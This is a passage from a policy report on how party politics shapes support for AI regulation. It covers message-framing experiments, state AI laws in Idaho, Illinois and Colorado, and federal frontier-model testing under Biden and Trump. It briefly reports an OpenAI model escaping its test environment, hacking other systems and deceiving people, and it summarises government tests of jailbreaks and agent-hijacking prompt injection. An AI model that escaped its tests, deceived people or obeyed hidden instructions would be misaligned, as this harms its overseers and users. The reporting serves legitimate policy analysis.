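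Some studies come close to testing how a sponsor's party affects support for an AI bill. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varies whether a government or a private company wrote a regulatory proposal, and whether its aim is safety or innovation, but it does not vary the party. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a trial that was due to run until November 1, 2026, with 600 to 800 participants. Some of them reflect on their economic identity and some on their cultural identity before they answer questions about AI policy and divide $100 among four organizations. The trial could help explain why people see AI as one kind of issue or another, but it would not measure the effect of a sponsor's party.

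Nobody knows how much Republican support for testing would fall if a Democrat proposed it, whether Democrats would react more strongly to a Republican proposal, or whether having a sponsor from each party would cancel the effect. We can't infer the answers from Cohen's results, because party positions on welfare were old and familiar when he ran his experiment, and party positions on AI testing are not.

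### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Frames often come with a remedy, and people's feelings about the remedy can affect whether they believe in the problem. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) argue that Republicans doubt climate science partly because they dislike the best-known solutions. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then read about a carbon tax or another government regulation to deal with the warming, while others read about a policy that relied on the free market, for example through new green technology.

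According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22 percent of Republicans who read about regulation as a solution to climate change believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the scientific statement they were shown had projected. Among those who read about a free-market solution, 55 percent did. The proposed policy made no difference to what Democrats believed. But liberals showed a similar tendency in an experiment on crime. Those who favored gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

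These experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. Only some of the participants in the climate experiment were Republicans, and the experiment split them by policy, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 33 points. The university's business school funded the work.

Ordinary surveys can't easily detect solution aversion because they show only that belief and policy views are correlated. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) asked people about climate change and about one of two policies, a cap-and-trade system or a carbon tax that returned the money it raised. Belief in climate change accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in Republicans' support for the policy and 15 percent in Democrats'. Doubt about climate change may have led Republicans to oppose the policy, but the researchers acknowledged that opposition to the policy may have produced the doubt.

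If the same thing happens with AI, a conservative who hears about loss of control mainly from people who want a new licensing agency may come to doubt the danger itself. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides some suggestive evidence. The research firm tested groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on four days in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial as they listened to messages to show their reactions from moment to moment. Conservatives were "grudgingly willing to accept government regulation" but responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy.

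The specific measures included having the Department of Energy test AI systems for risks, making companies report worrying incidents and requiring a "kill switch". In the first round, participants supported the measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Supporters of testing may therefore not need to convince people of the risk of catastrophe first. The result also suggests that the word "regulation" may reduce conservatives' support for AI policy more than the requirements it stands for.

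A better frame does not always help. A 2014 experiment, which its author described on the climate science blog RealClimate (2016), tested eight messages about climate change on 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents. None of the messages persuaded them. Each of the nine groups, including a control group, had only about 53 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The parties had also been arguing about climate for many years by 2014, so framing AI safety for conservatives may work better now than it would after a similar period of party conflict.

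### Distrusting the messenger

People also judge a warning by who gives it. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an experiment in which Yale students read identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on atomic submarines, for example, named either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* as its source. Across four topics, the share of students who moved toward an article's position, minus the share who moved away from it, was 23 percent for the trustworthy sources and about 7 percent for the others. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students still remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

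In the closest recent experiment, AI was the messenger. In December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT meant to change their mind. Beforehand, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party's sources. A stronger version also described the politics of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and included a photograph of him with Trump for Democrats or Nancy Pelosi for Republicans.

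Without a warning, people's agreement with their original belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strong warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced the persuasive effect by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 16 to 40 percent). The milder warning reduced it by 23 percent, and a warning about bias in no particular direction reduced it significantly less than either. Without a warning, 34 percent of people gave up their belief altogether, compared with 22 percent after the strong warning.

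Participants who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. The warning's effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats.

This applies to AI risk only by analogy. A chatbot that corrects people about rent control is quite different from a scientist who warns them about a dangerous model, and people may forgive perceived bias more readily in one than in the other. But the experiment suggests that a politician could reduce the influence of a testing agency's findings by persuading voters that its staff favor the other party, without disputing any particular test. The chatbot kept most of its influence, though, so such an attack wouldn't necessarily destroy a messenger's credibility.

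Engagious found what looks like distrust of the messengers in its first round. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. After the full extent of the attack on Hugging Face became public, the firm replaced the executives' warnings for the second round with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and deceived people. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reported a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

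It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from dropping the executives and how much from adding a real incident. The firm also made other changes to the script, including adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Its summary doesn't give the number of participants, the size of the effect, or the client or funder, so readers can't judge whether someone with an interest in the result paid for the research. Focus groups are useful for finding arguments to test, but they can't show how many voters an argument would persuade.

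The conservatives' reaction is a little surprising, because Republicans have come to view AI companies more favorably than Democrats do, as The Washington Times reported. Perhaps people who like a company's products or its politics can still regard its warnings as a sales pitch or an attempt to get rules that help the company. In an online experiment by Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa, negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation, and it made little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist. This doesn't contradict the chatbot experiment, however, because scientists and journalists are not obviously on opposite political sides.

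### Which messages move people

A message can change what people want from government without leading them to act on it. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to support the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two, and a control group read no statement.

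In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows changes from those figures and from the share who mentioned job losses when explaining their view.

| Change from the control group, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
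| Mention job losses | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces people's willingness to act, based on the results for the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which is the one most like a safety warning, increased demand for intervention without significantly changing how many people said they would sign a petition. Many more people said they would sign than did. Only about 3 percent of the whole sample signed on the website, and the researchers could not match those signatures to the statements people had read.

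The statements tended to weaken people's existing opinions. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. The results did not differ significantly by political ideology. This is some evidence that a politician can talk about AI without polarizing left and right. But the politician in the experiment had no party, and the statements were about the economy, so we can infer little about how voters would react if a named Republican or Democrat warned that humans could lose control of AI.

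The effects on policy views did not last either. When the team surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups. The effect of a single message evidently fades, though a campaign that repeats the message might have a longer-lasting effect. The Italian province of Bolzano funded the research, and the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin pays Battiston's salary.

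Advocates also want to know which danger to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. The test used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each person therefore saw each message a little over three times on average. A score of zero meant that people picked a message as most and least compelling about equally often.

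Messages about jobs scored highest, with children also near the top, and existential risk scored lowest overall. Messages about weapons did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which fits the idea that a security frame appeals to conservatives. Scores for the children theme varied least across messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist, without which the theme would have averaged zero. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one can make the whole theme look unpopular.

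The method ranks messages against each other. It doesn't show that any of them would change a person's mind or make them write to Congress, because the study had no control group. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper's acknowledgments list no funder. They support stronger AI safeguards and wanted messages that would build public demand for them. They regard extinction as a real risk but rejected it as a campaign theme, so their result is not simply what people worried about extinction would have wanted.

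A British trial reached a similar result. In March 2026, the research organization Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab asked donors for $52,750 for message experiments in the United States and Britain, but the request does not establish who paid for this trial.

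These results are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi. A headline about extinction can make people worry more about extinction and still be less likely than a story about jobs to make them act. The real incident in the Engagious script may have helped because it had already happened, rather than being a distant possibility.

The most motivating message may not lead to the law its advocates want. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will produce safety testing and independent audits, which could also catch more catastrophic dangers, but they acknowledge that the campaign might stall at age restrictions. Leicht raises a more basic objection in *Seductive Salience*. He argues that once an aspect of AI becomes a major public concern, AI politics turns volatile and follows the public mood more than the merits of a policy. An advocate who gets voters to care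 about AI by talking about jobs could then find them demanding protection from layoffs, with little interest in whether anyone tests frontier models.

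## Why did some early state AI laws pass unanimously and others split the parties?

State legislators have been voting on AI bills since 2019, knowing who sponsored them. Some of the earliest bills passed unanimously, while one passed on party lines. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by the political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, tries to explain the difference. It draws on a survey of state legislators and on the hearings, speeches and votes for five laws on bail, hiring, insurance and facial recognition, which Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022. None of these laws covered frontier models, and nobody has run an experiment on how a sponsor's party affects support for frontier testing, but the laws show where legislators who agreed that an AI system needed rules began to divide.

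### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff describe four partisan triggers, features of a bill or its debate that can lead legislators to fall back on party positions. One is the problem definition. Many legislators have a party line on racial discrimination, but few have one on software that outsiders can't inspect. Another is the policy tool. Requiring a company to disclose that it uses AI costs little, while creating a regulator revives old arguments about the size of government. A third is which stakeholders take part in the debate. A legislator who can't follow the technical argument can still see that insurers oppose a bill and civil rights groups support it.

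The remaining trigger is the policy subsystem, which consists of an established policy area, such as criminal justice or education, and the groups regularly involved in it, along with how they usually explain its problems and the remedies they favor. If legislators treat an AI bill as a criminal justice bill, they are likely to bring their existing disputes over criminal justice to it.

In 2019 AI had no policy area of its own, so sponsors could often choose one for their bills. Choosing the policy area in which a new issue has the best chance is called "subsystem shopping." It resembles venue shopping, an older idea in political science, in which advocates look for the court, agency or committee most likely to side with them. A subsystem shopper chooses the subject instead of the institution. For example, a senator who wants developers to test whether their models can break into a power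 company's network could present the requirement as computer security, consumer protection or a check on big technology companies. Each choice would bring different allies and opponents.

### What the legislators said

In December 2021 the team emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed the survey. About 65 percent of the respondents were Republicans (roughly 84 people) and 33 percent were Democrats (roughly 43).

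| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Government needs to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labor | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
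| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Sixty-five percent of all respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 45 percent supported requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products. The parties did not differ significantly on either question. Of the kinds of bill listed, only privacy legislation had more support than risk assessments. Respondents ticked every kind of bill they would support, so the other 55 percent did not necessarily oppose risk assessments.

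With only 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a finding of no significant difference is weak evidence of agreement. In a simple comparison of the two groups, the margin of error on the gap is about 18 points. The study's p-value for risk assessments is 0.20, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large one time in five. For groups this size, that p-value corresponds to a gap of about 12 points. So the parties may well have differed on risk assessments, but the survey was too small to confirm it.

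Republicans and Democrats clearly differed over the government's role. Most Republicans wanted some government oversight, but 53 percent preferred monitoring and incentives to formal regulation, and another 8 percent wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own AI expertise and capacity. A legislator could therefore favor making companies assess their risks and still oppose paying for a public body to check the results.

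Among particular uses of AI, the parties differed most over policing and the military. The wording may have contributed to the gap on policing, because the question came close to giving a party cue when it mentioned that civil rights groups and some researchers say predictive systems increase arrests in minority neighborhoods. But the question on autonomous weapons named no such groups, and its gap was slightly wider. Security arguments may therefore persuade Republicans when the danger is a criminal or a hostile country using AI, but be much less effective in support of limits on how American police and soldiers use it.

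The researchers also used principal component analysis on 12 of the questions to find the few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation in the answers. The main dimension, which ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern for ethics and regulation, accounted for 54 percent of the variation and had little relation to party. The second accounted for 21 percent and was more closely related to party. Only 91 legislators answered all 12 questions, but the result suggests that in early 2022 party did not yet determine most of what legislators thought about AI.

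### Idaho drops its bias test

A pretrial risk assessment tool estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released. Judges can use the estimate when they set bail. In February 2019, Representative Greg Chaney, a Republican, and Senator Cherie Buckner-Webb, a Democrat, proposed a bill on these tools. They presented it as a way to keep racial bias out of the courts, according to KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment*. The bill would have banned any tool not shown to be "free of bias". It would also have opened the tools' data and methods to the public and stopped their makers from claiming trade secrets in criminal cases.

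The bias test was harder to pass than it sounds. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) required a tool to predict successfully at the same rate for people in legally protected groups as for everyone else, and to have balanced error rates. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 defendants in one group would miss court or commit a new crime, compared with 200 of every 1,000 in another. If a tool gives a high-risk label to 70 percent of those who would and 20 percent of those who would not in both groups, its error rates are balanced.

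The tool's high-risk label is right for 280 of 400 people in the first group (70 percent) and 140 of 300 in the second (47 percent). Adjusting the tool to equalize those percentages would make its error rates unequal between the groups. If "predict successfully" refers to how often the high-risk label is right, and the groups' underlying rates differ, no tool that gives false alarms can meet both requirements.

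At the House committee's hearing, Kathy Griesmyer of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho testified that the tools could not avoid racial bias, because their predictions reflect disparities throughout the justice system (KTVB's *Predicting risk*). Representative Hartgen denied that the bias existed. More surprisingly, the state's criminal defense lawyers also opposed the bill. Mark Manweiler, speaking for them, said that the existing bail system was unfair to people without money, and that the bill would delay fixing this real problem to prevent a theoretical one.

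Chaney (2019) writes in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that people who used the tools came close to admitting that the tools would fail the test. He also told MuckRock, in *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools*, that the committee had become "bogged down" in how to establish whether a tool was biased.

The bill's supporters then changed their argument. Chaney told the committee that people at least needed to see inside the "black box". Michael Ekstrand, a professor at Boise State University, said he would like to study the tools if he could get the data, so supporters could present disclosure as a way to find out how biased the tools were. The ACLU brought up an earlier lawsuit over an algorithm that had led to cuts in some disabled people's Medicaid benefits. The case made the problem look like government use of secret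 software in general, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff see this as subsystem shopping because the debate moved away from criminal justice.

The committee narrowly approved the bill, and legislators then removed the bias test. On March 4 the House passed the new version 66–2, with one member of each party opposed (LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2019)). Hartgen voted yes. The Senate amended the bill and passed it 33–0, and the House passed the final text 60–0 (Idaho Legislature records). The law lets anyone inspect the data behind a tool and lets defendants see how it calculated their own scores.

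The American Bail Coalition, one of the bill's strongest supporters, had a commercial interest in it, because bail companies lose business if judges use risk scores to release people without bail. Jeff Clayton, who ran the trade group, was central to drafting and amending the bill. He told the committee that transparency was its most important part, whether or not anyone could solve the problem of racial bias. Yet on March 14, after the House had passed the version without the bias test, Clayton's JURIST article *The Black Box of Bail Algorithms* (2019) still described the bill as requiring certification that the tools were unbiased. The article cited an investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, into bias against Black defendants, so a business lobby was making a civil rights argument to a legislature that Republicans dominated.

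Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff call bail a disrupted industry, meaning an established business threatened by a new technology. They argue that because Republican legislators pay attention to business, they can come to support regulation when such an industry asks for it. In their survey, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups policymakers should listen to. The companies that build AI may also have less lobbying experience than the businesses they threaten.

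A major supplier of risk assessment tools didn't resist Idaho's law. The philanthropist John Arnold, whose foundation had developed a widely used tool, publicly agreed that the method behind such tools should be open to inspection.

Some Republicans may have cared more about bail than about transparency. The defense lawyers told legislators about a plan to expand risk assessments across the state in 2020 and end the constitutional right to bail. Chaney wrote that this "only added fuel" to most colleagues' support for the bill. But others liked the disclosure rule for its own sake. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group that scores legislation, rated the bill favorably because it would increase public access to information (Haunschild (2019), in *House Bill 118*).

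The disclosure law was still in the state code in 2026. Idaho also got a testing requirement, but from its Supreme Court. *In Re* (2024) approved two risk assessments and ordered courts to stop considering them unless they are validated locally every five years. The order does not mention racial bias.

### Illinois asks employers for more

Illinois began with a mild rule, a 2019 law requiring employers that use AI to analyze video interviews to tell applicants about it, explain how it works and get their consent. Legislators removed a requirement that the notice be in writing, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (2019). The House approved the final version 115–0 (LegiScan's *IL HB2557* (2019)), and nobody in the Senate voted against it (Bloomberg Law's *‘Hiring Robots’ Restrictions Passed by Illinois Legislature*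 (2019)).

Three witnesses, two of them representing the Chamber of Commerce, registered support for the bill at one House committee hearing. In the floor debate, Representative Davidsmeyer, a Republican, checked that the bill only required employers to inform applicants, then called it a good "personal protection bill".

In 2021 the legislature amended the law to deal with race. If an employer relies entirely on AI to decide which applicants get an in-person interview, it must report the race and ethnicity of those who do and don't get one. The state must then check the data for racial bias, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 53* (2021). All the sponsors were Democrats, but Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the bill as "dipping our toe in the water". The bill had no application, fee, certification or enforcement provisions. Other legislators still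 thought reporting would burden small businesses, and a small group of Republicans voted no in each chamber.

This pair of laws makes a useful comparison because the state and the technology stayed the same. But between 2019 and 2021 the problem the laws addressed changed from secrecy to racial bias, and the requirement changed from notice to reporting, so we can't tell which change lost the Republican votes. A vote on a bill that made employers report something unrelated to race, such as how many applicants the software rejected, would have made it easier to separate the two.

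### Colorado splits, then partly agrees

Colorado passed its two laws a year apart. The first, in 2021, was meant to stop insurers' algorithms from discriminating against protected groups. It required insurers to test their own systems and report the results, though Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff say it lacked enforcement. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. Legislators argued about how much racial bias there was in insurance, whether AI contributed to it, and whether the market or the government should correct it. The bill passed with Democratic votes over Republican opposition.

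The 2022 law was stricter. It temporarily stopped police and public schools from acquiring new facial recognition tools, set interim rules for the technology, and created a group to develop a longer-term policy. Yet it won Republican votes, including those of some vocal opponents of the insurance law.

Academics were the largest group of witnesses this time, and all six supported the bill. They discussed how well facial recognition works and whether it is biased. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017 with little lobbying experience. The people who would use the technology were divided. The state's association of police chiefs wanted a pause until there were regulations and reliable guidance, while the director of a law enforcement data-sharing group said facial recognition could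 improve public safety if reasonable laws governed its use.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff think the academics and the divided users helped keep Republicans from uniting against the bill. They think covering schools as well as the police also helped, because it made the debate less like an ordinary fight over criminal justice. In their survey, legislators of both parties on average ranked academics second among the groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects. But a list of witnesses can't show that testimony changed anybody's vote, and academics may be more willing to testify on a bill the parties aren't already fighting over.

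There is another possible explanation, which the table makes easier to see.

| Law | Whose use of AI | Main requirement | Republican votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Courts and counties | Open data and methods | None against the final text |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers | Notice, explanation and consent | None against |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers | Reports on applicants' race | A small block against |
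| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers | Self-testing for discrimination | Party-line opposition |
| Colorado, 2022 | Police and public schools | Pause on new tools, interim rules | Divided |

Colorado's facial recognition law and Idaho's bail law both restrained the government. Republicans who distrust regulation of business may be willing to limit how the state uses algorithms on people. Among the laws on private companies, only the mildest passed without opposition. A federal law on frontier testing would mainly restrain private companies, so the fight over Colorado's insurance law may be a better guide to it than the facial recognition vote, even though that insurance law was weaker.

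Race is the other obvious difference. Discrimination was the central problem in Colorado's insurance law, the only one of the five to pass on party lines. It was also central to the Illinois amendment, which a few Republicans opposed, although none had voted against the 2019 law. It was one of several problems in the facial recognition debate, where some Republicans supported the bill and others opposed it. Tests for whether a model can help make a biological weapon don't raise the issue of discrimination. They therefore have a better chance of bipartisan support than the insurance law did if racial bias was what divided legislators, but not if the burden on business mattered more. Five laws are too few to tell which explanation is right.

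### Agreement that may not survive a stronger rule

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff warn that the early agreement on mild rules may have been pseudo-consensus. A Republican might support requiring employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring because the rule costs businesses little, implies that the state accepts the practice and makes a tougher rule seem unnecessary. A Democrat might support the same requirement because nothing stronger can pass yet, and hope to strengthen it later. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, argued that notice alone might do nothing about discrimination while helping employers justify using AI.

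Of the three states, only Illinois later strengthened the same law, so it offers the only direct test of whether legislators would still agree on a stronger version. They mostly did, with only a small group of Republicans voting against the amendment. But the amendment was modest, because it required employers to report their figures and set no penalty if those figures revealed bias. We don't know how many Republicans would have supported the amendment if it had banned the software in that case.

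The first version of Idaho's bill was stronger and included a bias test. The test had a sponsor from each party, and its critics included defense lawyers who wanted fewer people jailed for being unable to afford bail, so the case is rather weak evidence that talk of racial bias triggers party loyalty. The test also seems to have failed because nobody could say how a tool would pass it. Dropping it removed both a disputed definition of the problem and an impractical policy.

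The Idaho compromise has a close parallel in frontier testing. Legislators may find it fairly easy to require developers to publish their evaluation results. To forbid a model's release until it passes, they would also have to agree on what counts as passing, and a bill could fail on that question before either party had taken a position on it.

### Who answered, and which bills are missing

The survey's response rate was about 2 percent. The respondents resembled state legislators as a whole in sex, experience and the share who served in a lower chamber, but 65 percent were Republicans, compared with 54 percent of all legislators. They were probably also more interested in AI than their colleagues, since the survey was optional. Nobody from California or Texas took part.

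The choice of laws to study probably makes early AI politics look more harmonious than it was. States considered about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, and Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff counted 19 that became law, excluding laws on self-driving vehicles and data privacy. Most of the 19 set up studies, added government capacity or encouraged the technology. Only six regulated AI. The researchers examined five, omitting an Alabama law on facial recognition partly because its records were hard to get.

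Comparing only enacted laws leaves out bills that died because the parties disagreed. Democrats controlled the legislatures in Illinois and Colorado, so they could pass a bill over Republican objections. In a state that Republicans controlled, the same disagreement would probably have stopped the bill from passing.

A broader study of state AI bills by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues gives some support to the idea that a bill's subject makes a difference. According to Grossmann's summary in *Making AI policy*, party alignments and the capacity of state institutions help explain where consumer protection laws on AI appear, as opposed to economic development laws. *How New Issues Become Polarized* adds that the study found a growing role for individual legislators' party and ideology, but did not find that one party's control of a state's government explained which states adopted AI laws.

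The evidence is also old for this subject. The survey ended before ChatGPT came out, and the laws covered software for narrow tasks, not the frontier models that some states have since regulated. Politicians and companies have had time to take sides. Clearview AI had almost no allies when it opposed Colorado's bill in 2022, but Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff say that AI developers' lobbying has since become better coordinated. A legislature that proposed a strict rule for AI companies today would probably face much more organized opposition.

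## What happened to federal model testing when the presidency changed party?

The federal government began testing frontier models under Joe Biden and has continued under Donald Trump. Surviving a change of power is a hard test of agreement between the parties, because Trump could have ended the program without asking Congress. But officials have renamed the testing body twice, its directors keep leaving, and the public has seen little of its work on particular models since June 2026. How much agreement the program shows therefore depends on which parts of it survived.

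### The AI Safety Institute under Biden

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about it and share the results of their own safety tests.

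That same week, the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. No statute created the institute, and it could not force companies to do anything. It started with about $10 million and a consortium of more than 280 outside members, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a reference page.

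The institute therefore needed companies to cooperate, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to do so in August 2024. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for publishing the results, and other frontier developers had no such agreement.

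Biden's order also covered civil rights. In it, the White House warned that AI was deepening discrimination in hiring, housing and health care, and promised "robust technical evaluations" as part of the response. This tied testing, a fairly uncontroversial policy tool, to a definition of the problem as discrimination, which had split Colorado's legislators over insurance. The institute's published tests did not cover discrimination, but a Republican who read only the order might reasonably have expected them to.

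### What the new administration removed

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting requirement, which had been developers' main obligation, but did not close the institute.

Three weeks later, in a speech about AI's opportunities, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry and suggested that large companies asking for safety rules might be seeking protection from competitors. He added that safety concerns still mattered. The administration left the institute out of the summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

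In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten the research agreement for members of the institute's consortium. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members. It also dropped an earlier request for work on models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth, and asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". Researchers who had joined to study discrimination therefore no longer had that task.

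The renaming in June changed less than it seemed to. The title of Axios' report shows that the administration had considered a name that kept the word "safety". An early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. On May 27, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described its purpose in terms that a Biden official could have used. In remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he imagined a customer asking, "Is this a safe model?" and then added, "we're not going to regulate it."

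The institute, renamed CAISI, was to seek voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies. Its duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments had a distinctly Republican emphasis. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said CAISI continued the institute's core mission and credited support from both parties. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned to keep the institute, so he had a reason to stress continuity.

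### The published tests, before and after

The institute published its two main reports on particular models in late 2024, both jointly with its British counterpart. One covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other OpenAI's o1. The testers had access before release and looked at whether the models could help with biological research, hacking, and software and AI development. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model they tried. They also tested Claude's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. Most of them worked.

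For its best-known report, from September 2025, CAISI downloaded the published models of the Chinese company DeepSeek and compared them with American ones on 19 benchmarks.

| | AI Safety Institute, late 2024 | CAISI, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1 |
| Access | From the developer, before release | Downloaded after release |
| Main subjects | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Ability, cost, security, Chinese government narratives |
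| Comparison | Earlier models | American models |

The testing methods changed less than the choice of models to test. In January 2025, days before Trump took office, the institute published work on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Its new attacks raised the success rate against an agent running on Claude from 11 to 81 percent. Eight months later, CAISI ran the same kind of test on DeepSeek's models and found that agents using the most secure of them were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents using American models.

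CAISI also reported that this DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Jailbreaks had usually worked on a leading American model only a year earlier, so a reader of the DeepSeek report alone might wrongly conclude that weak safeguards are a Chinese problem.

CAISI still tested for bias, but in the sense in which Republicans more often use the word. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading official narratives as American models did.

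The published reports make the shift toward China look larger than it was, because CAISI also kept testing American systems. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer for the customer. Combined with a hijacking attack, the flaws let an attacker take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within a business day.

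On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, to test their models before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), many had expected CAISI to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it had kept testing.

Keeping directors was harder. In April 2026 the administration forced out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted three months and was the third testing chief to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Burns's removal suggests that even a technical body can face a political test. It also makes recruitment harder,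 because many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them.

In the spring of 2026, NIST's consortium also removed "safety" from its name and added AI innovation and adoption to its goals (The National, 2026). But it still planned six groups on measuring and evaluating AI. The testing center was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump now prefers "super intelligence" as the term for all AI. NIST describes the center as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The SSTI newsletter quoted the same phrase from the 2025 announcement.

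### The June 2026 order

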